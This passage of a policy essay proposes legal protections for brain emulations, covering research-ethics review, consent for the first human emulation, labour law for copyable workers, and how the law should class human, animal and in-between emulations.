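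Mertz, Hetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics*, add that the tools animal committees use give too little weight to the animals' interests, and that harm to animals and benefits to humans are not comparable. Strict rules can also encourage researchers to move to countries with looser ones. This practice, called "ethics dumping", would be especially easy with emulations. Medicines regulators could discourage it by refusing results from any experiment that would have been illegal at home.

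These findings show that committees are inconsistent. They do not show that subjects would be as safe without committees, but they are a reason to improve committees and not to rely on them alone. In 1969, for example, a panel of mostly doctors reviewed the Tuskegee syphilis study and let it continue. The study ended only in 1972, after a newspaper exposed it. The men in the study had no seat on the panel and did not know what the researchers were doing.

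Metzinger warns in a Gizmodo article that the first conscious machines would have no representatives on any ethics committee, and emulations could easily end up in the same position. American rules on prison research offer a model, since they require the review board to include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners. A board that reviews experiments on emulated persons should include an emulated person, and one that reviews experiments on emulated mice should have a member whose only job is to argue for the mice.

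The Belmont Report describes a dilemma over whether to let prisoners volunteer for research. Turning them away denies them a choice that other people have, but prison conditions may subtly pressure them into agreeing. An emulation could feel similar pressure from its host, so the law could let it volunteer for anyone's research except its host's.

### The first human emulation

No emulated person could sit on the board that approved the first human emulation, and the emulation could not consent beforehand because, as Chomanski points out, nobody can accept or reject being created. A strict reading of the Nuremberg Code would forbid the attempt, because the code requires the subject's own consent. It would also forbid all research on babies, so later codes made exceptions. The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki lets a representative consent for someone who cannot, but only if the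 research is likely to benefit that person or carries minimal risk and burden.

The first emulation would involve far more than minimal risk, so the exception depends on benefit. If the original person survives as the emulation, starting it is like performing an experimental operation that she agreed to before the anaesthetic. If the emulation is a new person, starting it is more like conceiving a child, which nobody does for the benefit of a child who does not yet exist. A committee should assume the emulation is a new person, because otherwise the original person's consent would excuse almost any risk.

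In 1972 the theologian Paul Ramsey used a similar argument against in vitro fertilisation. He argued that doctors could not rule out harm to the first child without taking the risk, and that the child could not consent to it. Louise Brown, the first child conceived this way, was born healthy six years later, and millions of children have followed. Ramsey's rule would have prevented all these births, which suggests that it was too strict, even if he was right about what doctors knew in 1972.

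A first emulation would be riskier than a first IVF baby in one way, because a faulty embryo usually dies before it can feel anything, whereas a faulty emulation might start as an adult mind in distress. Metzinger favours banning all research that might create artificial consciousness, while other philosophers would allow it with safeguards. If legislators temporarily banned running human emulations, the safeguards below would be reasonable conditions for lifting the ban.

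The Nuremberg Code requires researchers to build on the results of animal experiments. For emulations, that would mean first producing emulated mice, and probably monkeys, that keep specific memories from their biological lives and show no unexplained distress. If each human attempt has a probability *q* of producing a damaged emulation, a laboratory that keeps trying will produce an average of *q*/(1 − *q*) damaged people before its first success. That average is nine if *q* is 90 per cent, one if it is 50 per cent and about 0.1 if it is 10 per cent. The committee should set a maximum for *q* in advance and refuse permission if the animal work cannot support an estimate of *q*.

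The person whose brain is scanned should be under no pressure, understand the chance of damage, and leave instructions about what to do if the emulation wakes up damaged. A prisoner would be a convenient source for the first brain scan, but a bad choice. In 1993, Texas executed Joseph Paul Jernigan, who had agreed to leave his body to science. The Visible Human Project, run by the US National Library of Medicine, froze his body, ground it away a millimetre at a time and photographed each layer to make a digital atlas of the human body. Jernigan had not known his body would be used this way.

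Engineers could start by silencing the emulation's pain pathways and running it for a second, then pausing it to compare its activity with recordings from the original brain. The next run could last a minute, and a later one could last long enough to ask the emulation how it felt. An independent representative should watch every run and be able to order a pause. The Belmont Report gives representatives a comparable power to withdraw a subject who cannot decide for themselves.

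Sandberg is unsure whether scientists could store a flawed emulation and try to make a better one. Animal law would require staff to kill a mouse that was likely to remain in serious pain, and human research ethics has no equivalent rule. Pausing an emulation ends the suffering without killing the person, an option neither set of rules considered. But a laboratory could also use pauses to hide its failures, so a court should review each one at fixed dates, and engineers should keep working on a repair. The laboratory should not start another emulation from any scan until it has paid for the damaged one's storage, treatment and future running.

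## How could labour law protect workers who can be copied?

Research would use only a few emulations. A company with one good emulated bookkeeper could run a thousand copies and sell their labour, so most emulated persons might be workers. Labour law assumes that an employer who wants another skilled worker has to find one, and that an hour lasts equally long for everybody. But an employer could copy an emulation, and emulations could run at different speeds.

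### Why wages would fall

The fullest account of the economics is Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), which uses standard economic theory to predict a world where emulations do most of the work. Suppose that bookkeepers earn $20 an hour and that running an emulated one costs $1 an hour. A company that starts another copy gets nearly $20 worth of work for $1, so it and its competitors keep adding copies. This lowers the price of bookkeeping until an extra hour is worth only the $1 it costs. If halving the price doubles the amount that customers buy, a city with 1,000 bookkeeping jobs at $20 an hour ends up with 20,000 at $1. Customers still spend $20,000 an hour, but all of it pays for computing, and the city's living bookkeepers cannot feed themselves on $1 an hour.

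Hanson gave io9 a more exact formula in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever is needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Training that cost $100,000, spread over 1,000 copies who each work 2,000 hours, would add five cents an hour. In the book, he expects almost all wages to end up within about four times the hardware cost, or at most $4 here.

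Copying can drive down wages even if most emulations refuse to be copied. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If a few lawyers reason as she does, they keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest that any one of them will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of one woman. A copy might also begin life in debt for its hardware.

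Leisure makes the competition worse. An emulation that works for eight hours and spends the other sixteen awake costs $24 a day, or $3 for each hour worked. A copy that the host starts in the morning and deletes after eight hours of work costs $1 for each hour worked. Hanson calls these short-lived copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work.

In a passage of his book that Econlib reproduces, Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing. He also assumes that emulations arrive while other AI is less than halfway to human ability. He told io9 that AI would need two to four centuries to match people at most tasks, but it has advanced far faster. If ordinary software could do the accounts for 50 cents an hour, nobody would hire an emulation that cost $1 an hour to run, and the problem would be how to support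 unemployed emulations. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about human workers, though it says technical progress might hold wages up for a time.

### A minimum wage that comes back as rent

The host both employs the emulation and rents it the computer it runs on. If the law set a minimum wage of $10 an hour, the host could pay $10 and charge $10 for runtime that costs it $1. An hour of work would still cost the host $1, so running 20,000 copies would still be profitable.

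Britain limits a similar practice, in which employers recover wages by charging workers for housing. The government's *National Minimum Wage and Living Wage* guidance allows employers to count at most £11.10 a day of housing towards the minimum wage from April 2026, and no food or other benefits. The Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* lists the adult minimum as £12.71 an hour, so a day's housing counts for less than an hour's pay. The official manual *Accommodation and accommodation offset* allows employers to charge more, but the worker's pay must still reach the minimum after the excess is deducted. If a worker earns the minimum for eight hours and pays £30 a day in rent, the law treats the pay as about £10.35 an hour, which is illegal.

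Legislators could cap the rent a host charges for runtime at the cost of the computing. The host would then pay each copy $10 an hour, take back $1 in rent and spend that $1 on computing, so an hour's work would cost it $10. The host would find it profitable to run 2,000 copies, and each would keep $9 an hour. The host should also have to pay in money. The International Labour Organization's *Protection of Wages Convention* (1949) prohibits employers from paying cash wages in vouchers or coupons, and runtime credits that worked only on the host's own machines would be much the same.

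Hanson objects that high wages would encourage slavery. Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who explains Russian serfdom by arguing that landowners have no reason to own a peasant they could hire for the cost of feeding him. Serfdom grew in Russia when new land made free labour expensive. In the bookkeeping example, each hidden copy would save its owner $9 an hour, and a hundred working round the clock would save $21,600 a day. Hanson would instead let wages fall to near subsistence.

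He is right about the temptation, but low wages would not remove it. A free emulation that wanted its evenings off would still cost $3 for each hour worked, compared with $1 for a captive that had none. The gap would close only if free workers gave up their evenings too. Making hidden copies easier to find would be better. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that a digital inspector could search private computers, report only whether it had found a crime, and forget the rest of the search. If the inspector were an emulated person, it would also need protection as a worker, because it would be reset after every search.

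### Whose clock?

In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson predicts that typical emulations would run at 1,000 times human speed. A worker at that speed would live through 8,000 hours in an eight-hour shift, about four years of full-time work. If an ordinary clock measured a 48-hour limit on the working week, the host could demand 48,000 hours of work as the worker experiences them.

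Pay by the office clock would also go wrong, because a worker running at a thousand times human speed and paid $10 an hour would earn one cent for each hour they experienced. Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that subjective time is the right measure of how much a longer life benefits a digital mind. Subjective time also suits rules on working hours, pay and rest. Otherwise, a host could grant a sixteen-hour break but slow the worker to a thousandth of human speed, so that the break felt like 58 seconds.

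Protections that depend on people outside the emulation would be too slow for workers who run much faster than humans. To a worker running 1,000 times faster, a month's notice would feel like 82 years and a six-month tribunal case like 500 years. Fast workers therefore need a right to slow down, or to pause until a date they choose, while they wait for a reply.

Employers should also need a worker's consent to change its speed. During one fast shift, the worker would experience eleven months away from its family, while less than a day passed for them.

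### When losing a job means deletion

An employer that also hosts its emulated workers can dismiss one by deleting it. "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well," Hanson suggests in Reason's review, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. He reasons that erasing every copy of a trained emulation would be a great loss, but erasing a copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small one. The reviewer questions this. Hanson counts the loss to the world, but the deleted copy could itself lose decades of life.

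Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete minds often, because a company could immediately replace an outdated mind with the newest version. They describe minds that would be psychologically adult from the start and could live for a very long time, but would probably exist only briefly. If dying young is a great deprivation for somebody who could have lived long, such minds would have an especially strong claim to resources that extended their lives.

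Labour law could ensure that a dismissed worker lost its wages but kept running while it looked for another job or another host. If it found neither, it could retire at a slow speed, which Hanson thinks would be very cheap. At a thousandth of human speed, running the emulation in the example would cost $8.76 a year, so at a 2 per cent return the host would need to deposit only $438 for its upkeep, compared with $438,000 at normal speed. However, the emulation would experience less than nine hours in each calendar year, so slow retirement would be close to a long pause.

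Such a guarantee would change the market for spurs. Hanson predicts that emulations will think of a spur that ends as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. Some may, but a copy that agreed in the morning to be ended could change its mind by evening, and its earlier agreement should not bind it. If every spur claimed its $438, an eight-hour job would cost about $55 more per hour, and few companies would use spurs. If one spur in a hundred claimed it, the added cost would average 55 cents per hour. The guarantee would also give hosts a reason to choose people whose copies never ask to go on.

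### Unions of one mind

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. He expects members to trust one another more than identical twins do, and clans to negotiate over pay as a unit. A clan could agree on its demands quickly, but its members would share weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could experiment on copies of a mind to find its vulnerabilities and then exploit them across the whole clan. An employer could repeatedly rehearse pay talks against a private copy of the clan's negotiator. The law should forbid employers to run copies of anyone they are bargaining with.

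Strike ballots would need protection too, because a host could start a thousand copies of the one member who opposed the strike. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that in political elections, people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with their copies. In a workplace, it would be simpler to count only the workers who were already running when the dispute began.

Hanson imagined in 1994 that a family of copies might limit its own numbers to control the price of its labour. A single family could rarely keep wages up, since the employer could hire copies of somebody else, so emulations would need agreements that covered a whole trade. Competition authorities might call such agreements cartels, so the law would have to exempt them, as many countries exempt unions.

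A host could break a strike by restoring older copies of the strikers. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save archive copies every five minutes of their own time, so a host with access to the archive could pause the strikers and restart them from copies saved the week before anyone complained. The restored workers would be willing to work because they would know nothing about the dispute. Some countries already restrict the hiring of replacements during a strike. For emulations, the law should ban anyone from starting or restoring a copy of a striker until the dispute is over. It should also ban the host from pausing the strikers, which would be a kind of lockout.

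A statute for emulations should expressly state the right to strike, because it would be unwise to rely on existing treaties for it. The ILO (2023) acknowledged, in a document filed at the International Court of Justice, that its two main conventions on unions and bargaining do not specifically recognise the right, although the people who prepared the first seem to have taken it for granted.

### Forced labour

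Work can be forced even if it is well paid. The ILO's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) defines forced labour as work that someone exacts from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and that the person has not offered to do voluntarily. States that ratify it must make forced labour a crime, with adequate and strictly enforced penalties. ILO (2007), a survey by the organisation's experts, interprets the definition broadly. The threatened penalty can be the loss of a right or privilege, and an offer made under threat is not voluntary. Workers who agreed freely keep the right to leave after reasonable notice, so no law may tie them to a job indefinitely.

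If an emulated person counts as a "person", many cases are easy to decide. A host that threatens to delete or slow down a worker is threatening a penalty. Taking away comfortable virtual surroundings from a worker who declines an extra shift could also be a penalty. The ILO's experts condemn employers who keep migrants' identity documents to stop them from leaving, and a host that refused to release a worker's data would be doing something worse. The emulation would be free to resign even if the original had promised service before the scan.

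It is harder to classify a host that threatens nobody but switches off any emulation that does not pay $1 an hour. An emulation it hosts must work or stop existing. The ILO's experts regard the need to earn a living as forced labour only when it is combined with other factors for which the employer or the state is responsible. A host that rents machines to emulations started elsewhere could reasonably say that it is no more responsible for their need than a grocer is for hunger. But a host that started an emulation in order to employ it created the need, and should not be able to use this defence.

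Without legal personhood, an emulation could not bring any of these complaints. *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a 2021 JURIST commentary by João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin on the television series *Upload*, describes how fear of deletion could drive uploaded people to do endless intellectual work for a company that owns whatever they create. Marinotti and Lubin point out that the US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and that a Chinese court gave Tencent the rights to articles written by a program it had made. An emulated novelist would need a statute that made it the legal author of its books.

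### Would the workers mind?

Hanson thinks that most emulations would be glad to exist. They need not suffer hunger, pain, sickness or exhaustion, and beautiful virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running their minds. Econlib (2016) quotes him as saying that near-subsistence wages were the norm for almost all animals and, until a few hundred years ago, almost all humans. He compares emulations that would rather have many poor copies than one rich one to parents who would rather have children than a life of leisure. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he asks critics to find out what the residents of the emulation era enjoy and take pride in before rejecting it.

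Copied workers' contentment would be weaker evidence for Hanson's view because the market would have selected for it. In his 1994 essay, Hanson predicts that lenders would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because their copies would be the most likely to repay. The economist Bryan Caplan, in another post on Econlib (2016), objects that companies would mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Bostrom and Shulman worry that copies of one unusually compliant person could become "an enormous exploited underclass", so they think informed consent is not enough to protect digital minds.

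Workers selected for their contentment can still be content, as someone who loves the cold can be happy in Antarctica. But if employers choose workers because they will accept almost anything, the workers' acceptance is poor evidence that the terms are fair. Their acceptance also does nothing for the emulations they undercut, who may want evenings off.

Hanson could reply that a $10 minimum wage would prevent the existence of 18,000 people who would have been glad to be alive. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss. A labour law can still reasonably favour the workers who exist, since they are the ones low wages would hurt.

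### Limits on copying

Shulman and Bostrom argue that a state that gives everybody a basic income, meaning a regular payment, would have to favour humans or restrict copying. If a country divided $1 trillion a year among 100 million people, each would get $10,000. If 900 million copies joined them, each would get $1,000, which would not support a human or an emulation running at normal speed.

Supporters of limits on copying admit that similar limits on human births would infringe people's freedom to reproduce. But they ask us to imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would then probably limit births, either by a quota or by requiring parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs. They argue that if we would accept such rules for humans with that ability, we may apply them to digital minds that have it.

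The objection that limits on copying restrict the freedom to have children is strongest when an emulation wants a copy for its own reasons, such as companionship. A deposit, like the one a host would pay before starting an emulation, would restrict that choice less than a quota. It would still let rich emulations copy themselves and prevent poor ones from doing so, a wealth test that human parents do not face. But the objection does not apply to a company that starts 20,000 bookkeepers, because the company is hiring staff. When an emulation sells copies of itself to an employer, the law should treat the sale as hiring too.

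Shulman and Bostrom also compare three ways to divide resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit: all to the humans, all to the digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and 0.01 per cent to the humans. Digital minds could make the world so rich that the third option might be over 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. This shows that humans and digital minds need not be enemies, but it does not settle how employers and copied workers should divide the income. If hosts owned the hardware and paid subsistence wages, the copies could produce almost all the wealth without accumulating any.

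### Four remedies compared

The bookkeeping example shows how differently the main remedies would work.

| Rule | Bookkeeping jobs | What each copy gets beyond its runtime at work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | Nothing | |
| $10 minimum wage, rent capped at cost | 2,000 | $9 an hour | Hidden copies save the host $9 an hour |
| Each worker runs day and night at the host's expense | About 6,700 | 16 free hours a day | No money to spend in them |
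| $9 an hour tax on each working copy | 2,000 | Nothing | The copies gain only if the state spends the money on them |
| Each emulation controls its own copying | Up to 20,000 | Whatever its clan can negotiate | Other clans can undercut it |

In 1994, Hanson advised politicians who felt they had to act to tax uploads and copies instead of forbidding them, and to compensate the people who lost out. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. A $9 tax also creates the same temptation to hide copies as a $10 minimum wage, so his warning about serfdom applies equally to his own proposal. The minimum wage gives the $18,000 an hour to the 2,000 working copies, while the tax gives it to the state, which can use it to support displaced human bookkeepers and emulations without work. A legislature could combine a $6 minimum wage with a $4 tax, which would leave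 each copy $5 an hour.

Control over their own copying would do little for emulations' wages unless their clan, the group of copies made from one person, had a rare skill. But they need that control for their safety. Hanson warns that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, they might make millions more and torture them into working in secret.

Guaranteed runtime should come first, because a worker whose employer can switch it off is unlikely to report that its rent is too high. A country acting alone would also find the guarantee much easier to keep than a high minimum wage. Hanson told io9 that strict jurisdictions would lose business to permissive ones. In the example, running each worker day and night raises the cost of an hour's bookkeeping from $1 to $3, and the minimum wage raises it to $10.

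## Where should the law draw lines between human, animal and in-between emulations?

A host that had to pay emulated persons a minimum wage would save money by using workers who did not legally count as persons. It might use an emulation of a child's brain, an emulation from a poor scan, or an emulated monkey with some human parts added. The law easily sorts living beings into humans and animals because almost nothing alive falls in between. Emulations could fall almost anywhere between the two, and hosts could choose where their workers fell.

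### Three ways to divide emulations

Singer's principle of equal consideration would support a single statute for every emulation that can feel. The statute would not have to treat them all identically, since a mouse could not use a vote, but it would need a common rule for conflicts. If officials weighed every emulation's interests against everyone else's, the interests of the host's customers might outweigh an emulated person's refusal of an edit. If nobody could use any emulation without its consent, all research on emulated mice would stop because mice cannot consent, and that would include research that spared living mice.

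Legislators could instead pass a separate statute for each species of origin. An inspector could then classify an emulation from its scanning records without judging its intelligence. This would be hard to defend once an emulation's abilities no longer matched those of its species. If engineers gave an emulated chimpanzee more memory and a voice, until it could ask for a lawyer, the law would still class it as an animal because of its ancestry. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that ancestry cannot lower anyone's moral status.

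Another option is to give every emulation that might feel a minimum level of welfare protection, and to give persons human rights as well. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a similar position in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) under the name "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people may sacrifice an animal if others gain more than it loses, but may not sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. Research law already treats laboratory mice and human volunteers in roughly these two ways.

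Nozick doubted that utilitarianism fully explains how we should treat even animals, and emulation gives a new reason to agree with him. Suppose that an hour of agony for a mouse is as bad as 10,000 hours of contentment are good, and that running an emulated mouse costs a tenth of a cent an hour. A host could then outweigh an hour of torture by spending just over $10 on contented mice. A strict utilitarian would reply that the host should run the contented mice without torturing any, but a regulator who checked only whether a project's total benefits exceeded its harms would approve it.

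Critics of Nozick's formula, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", argue that animals' interests should not simply be added up and traded off. Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that many animals have some capacity to choose how they live, and so have rights, though weaker ones than people have. Christine Korsgaard uses Kant's own theory against the formula in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that when we treat our aims as worth pursuing, we rely partly on the fact that things can be good or bad for us, which is equally true of animals. On either view, a host could not justify torturing some emulated mice by keeping others content. A welfare floor therefore needs some absolute limits, such as a ban on severe and lasting pain, as well as a duty to weigh harms.

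The floor should also cover more than pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) uses evidence about pain to identify which animals might be sentient (able to feel), but acknowledges that sentience involves more than pain. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* argues that legal standards should therefore consider which parts of an animal's experience captivity impoverishes, with a separate profile for each kind of animal. An emulated mouse built without a pain system would still need company and something to explore.

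### Would today's law reach an emulated mouse?

Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 protects vertebrates, which it defines as animals of the sub-phylum Vertebrata. A prosecutor might argue that a model copied from a mouse should be classified with mice, but biologists use sub-phyla to classify organisms, and a court reading a criminal statute would probably give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. Ministers could not easily bring such models under the Act with their power to extend it to invertebrates, because the Act defines invertebrates as animals too.

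Other statutes have the same gap. British law on animal experiments protects "living" vertebrates and cephalopods. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which set up a committee to examine how government policy affects animals, covers vertebrates, cephalopods, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs. The American Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research, so a laboratory mouse would lose no protection under that Act by being emulated.

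Parliament could add a sentence saying that an emulation made from a protected animal's brain counts as an animal of that kind. This would write into law Sandberg's rule that an emulation should get the same treatment as its original. It would also copy every gap in the existing statutes, which might be a reasonable compromise to get the change passed.

Enforcing the law would be harder than drafting it. The 2006 Act relies on inspectors finding an animal and the person responsible for it. If somebody put an emulated mouse online, thousands of people could be keeping copies on their laptops within a day. Inspectors could realistically police only the publishers who distributed the file and the companies that rented out computers to run it.

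### The fly that played Doom

The first practical dispute began in September 2026, when hobbyists downloaded the new map of the male fruit fly's nervous system. Ferreira (2026), in *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*, reports that a graduate student, Evan Sinclair Smith, started the craze by putting a simulation based on the map into Minecraft. Others had the simulated fly trade bitcoin or retire to a "fruit fly heaven", and one entrepreneur programmed it to be attracted to other males. Reddit users soon began arguing about the ethics of these uses.

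One project connected the simulation to the shooting game Doom. According to a developer's post that Gizmodo (2026) reproduces, damage in the game stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement. In living flies, these cells help signal punishments such as electric shocks. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who thought people were torturing the virtual fly, and replies that the models are not conscious and that nobody is tormenting anything.

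Mineault is very probably right, since the models leave out so much of how a fly's neurons work. Some of them barely run at all. The developer of *FlyJack*, in which a fly plays blackjack, publishes a list of what is real in it, which includes the wiring and the simulation of that wiring. But each decision replays one of five trials run beforehand, the leg movements are scripted, and the connections between neurons never change. Even if the simulation could feel, it would have felt something only during those trials, and playing another hand would add no new feeling.

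The Doom project would be legal under separate statutes for each species and under Sandberg's rule, because living flies have no legal rights that an emulation could inherit. It would also be legal under a single statute for feeling emulations or a welfare floor, because there is no good reason to think that this model feels. A faithful emulation of a fly would be less trivial, and the designs would treat it differently. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the research on insect pain and found that adult flies met six of their eight criteria, which they counted as strong evidence of pain. British welfare law gives living fruit flies no protection, so a welfare floor might protect a faithful emulation better than a living fly.

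Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, objects instead to the lack of respect. Webb thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient and does not want the games to stop. But the map came from a living creature, and people who treat it as a toy may treat a map of a cat or a human baby the same way. Downes (2026), in a commentary on Webb's post, adds your nephew's brain and your own to the list.

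This prediction is doubtful. People have swatted flies for centuries while prosecuting those who torture cats, so contempt for one animal does not reliably spread to another. But the law that protects cats defines animals biologically and would not protect an emulated cat, so Webb has a point about where the series might lead.

Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it makes people harsher to one another, and a legislator might use that argument to ban cruel games even if nothing in them can feel. But the same argument would cover most shooting games, and such a ban would probably fail in US courts. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty in *United States v. Stevens* (2010) and California's ban on selling violent video games to children a year later. A ban on hurting simulated animals would therefore be much safer legally if it applied only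 where there was a realistic possibility of a victim. A modest first step would be to require publishers of brain models to provide a list like FlyJack's, stating what runs live, what can learn, and whether the program sends any punishment signals.

### A threshold or a sliding scale

A legislature that set minimum welfare standards and gave rights to persons would still need to decide who counts as a person. It could give everybody above a threshold of ability the same rights, or let protection rise gradually with ability.

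*Moral limits of brain organoid research*, which concerns small pieces of brain tissue grown in laboratories from stem cells, distinguishes two kinds of sliding scale. On the first, equal interests count equally, but a cleverer being may suffer more or have more interests to protect. On the second, the same interest counts for more in a cleverer being. If an emulated person and an emulated mouse had equally bad headaches, the first scale would treat the headaches alike, but give the person extra protection for plans and friendships that the mouse lacks. The first scale seems fairer, and it roughly matches how welfare scientists work out what each species needs.

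If the law gave more weight to the interests of beings with greater mental capacities, an emulation engineered to have twice the memory and foresight of an ordinary adult would outrank every biological human. Nozick raised a similar worry about beings from another galaxy who might stand to us as we stand to animals. There is also no single scale for ranking beings, because a being could be high on one dimension of experience and low on another. In 2020 Birch and colleagues described five dimensions on which animals' experience may vary: richness of perception, richness of feeling, unity, extent through time, and strength of the sense of self.

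A threshold avoids ranking people. John Rawls compared it to a circle, where some points lie nearer the centre but all the points inside are equally inside. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan similarly proposes equal respect for everyone above a threshold of psychological capacity and a weighing of interests below it. The weakness is that a slight difference in the ability to plan could make one emulation free to leave and another somebody's property.

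Legislators could give equal rights to all beings above a threshold and give those below it protection that varies with their needs. But any threshold that excluded dogs and pigs would also exclude some humans.

McMahan accepts this. He argues that people with the most severe cognitive disabilities from birth have capacities no higher than those of some animals, and that being human does not by itself make a moral difference. He concludes that we should treat animals much better and believe less strongly in the special sanctity of these human lives. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, replied in *At the Margins of Moral Personhood* (2005) that McMahan misses the moral importance of being somebody's child and having a place among other people. She has also criticised philosophers for comparing people like her daughter with animals while knowing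 very little about such people. McMahan can answer that love gives a family reasons to care for somebody, but does not explain why strangers owe that person more than they owe a chimpanzee.

Human rights law matches Kittay's view, and there is good reason for that even if McMahan is right about the philosophy. Officials have a terrible record of judging who falls below a line. In 1927 the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck as "feeble-minded", after a social worker testified that Buck's baby did not look quite normal. Later research found no sign that Buck was disabled, and her daughter made the school honour roll. Emulations would face the same danger, and whoever profits from an emulation's low score could also cause it.

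### Paying hosts to do damage

Suppose a host must spend $20,000 a year to meet its duties to an emulated person and $2,000 to meet the minimum welfare standard for an emulated animal, and regulators score ability from 0 to 100. A host with an emulated bookkeeper could remove anything the job doesn't require, such as the bookkeeper's love of music, plans for next year and sense of grievance. The table shows the yearly cost of the host's duties under three rules.

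| Ability left | Duties rise steadily with ability | Full duties only from a score of 60 | Duties fixed by human origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 70 | $14,600 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 59 | $12,620 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 30 | $7,400 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

Under a sliding scale, hosts gain from any damage to an emulation, while under a threshold they gain only from damage that takes it below the line. But a host with an emulation just above the line could save $18,000 a year with one small edit. So a threshold does not remove the incentive to degrade emulations, and it makes the incentive stronger for borderline ones.

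A ban on editing emulations without their consent would not stop a host from editing the stored scan before running it. *Moral limits of brain organoid research* recommends something similar for brain tissue. Researchers should use organoids with the lowest degree of consciousness that suits the experiment, and might edit the genes to reduce their capacity for consciousness further. That is sensible for tissue that would never have become a person. If a company did it to a scan of a woman's whole brain, it would be creating a brain-damaged adult to avoid the rights a healthy one would have.

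People have exploited such a rule before. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, and defenders of slavery then cited their ignorance as proof that they could not manage freedom. Swiss animal law, which protects the dignity of animals, could help prevent this. It requires justification for profoundly interfering with an animal's appearance or abilities, even if the animal feels no pain. A similar rule for emulated animals would stop a host from reducing a mouse's abilities just to make it cheaper to keep.

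The strongest remedy is to presume that any emulation made from a human brain has human rights, whatever it can do. A host would then gain nothing by damaging an emulation to lower its status. But the host might instead enhance an emulated monkey until it could almost do human work such as accounting. The law should therefore let ability raise an emulation's status, so that an animal emulation that came to reason like a person would gain a person's rights. Each emulation would get the higher of the statuses set by its origin and its abilities.

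The presumption should be rebuttable, because it would otherwise cover scraps of tissue. Before running a model, the host would have to persuade an independent tribunal that the model could not feel and had no prospect of becoming a person. Hosts should not be able to cite damage they caused to the model as evidence.

### An infant's brain

An emulated human newborn would fail any test of reasoning, and an adult pig would do better on many tests. A law that used a threshold of ability would class the newborn as an animal, which is a strong reason to favour the presumption of human rights.

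Children's law shows how to give full rights to somebody who cannot use them yet. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives every child the right to life and development from the start. Parents guide the child in using these rights in line with the child's "evolving capacities", and adults must give the child's views more weight as the child matures. In *Gillick* (1985), Britain's highest court held that a child under 16 could consent to medical treatment once she had enough understanding and intelligence to grasp what it involved. The power to decide grows with ability, but the protection stays the same. That avoids the incentive in the table, since a host would save nothing by keeping a child immature.

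The right to development would matter more for an emulated baby than for a living one. A human brain roughly doubles in size in its first year, but a scan records it at a single moment. Unless the model included the rules by which brains grow, the emulation might remain a newborn forever. Some people might want a baby that never grew up, and a company could sell them one. The law should forbid anyone to run an infant's emulation until animal studies showed that such models mature normally. Until then, parents who had their dying baby's brain preserved could keep the scan but not run it.

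Age limits would also need care. At ten times human speed, an emulated child would live through 18 years in less than two calendar years, and a law that counted calendar years would treat it as a child until it had lived for 180. The test in *Gillick* would suit emulations better because it depends on what the individual child understands. Neither the host nor anyone it pays should make that assessment.

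### A damaged scan

A scan that lost too much detail might produce an emulation with an adult's emotions but no language and few memories. The presumption would give it human rights, and it would receive, as far as possible, the support given to adults with reduced abilities. But supporters usually rely on what a person used to want, and this emulation may never have been able to want anything complicated.

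The guardian should treat the original's tastes as suggestions to test. If she loved choral music, the guardian could try playing it, but the emulation may find it frightening. What the emulation approaches and avoids would be better evidence than the original's history, as with Thorpe's buffalo, and the guardian should prefer changes that can be undone. The guardian must be independent of the host, which might otherwise report that the emulation seemed happiest when working.

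Some scans would be so poor that the model showed no organised activity when it ran. Doctors diagnose brain death with prescribed tests, which more than one doctor may have to confirm. A tribunal could similarly let a host stop a model once independent engineers had confirmed that it showed no organised response to anything. If the host's own edits had reduced a working emulation to that state, stopping it might be acceptable, but the host should be held responsible for a death.

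### A single region

Neuroscientists may want to emulate one part of a human brain, such as the hippocampus, which helps form memories. If every such model had human rights and required a £50,000 deposit, a student who ran a thousand versions of a small patch of cortex would owe £50 million. This would make research into epilepsy and dementia more expensive without protecting anyone.

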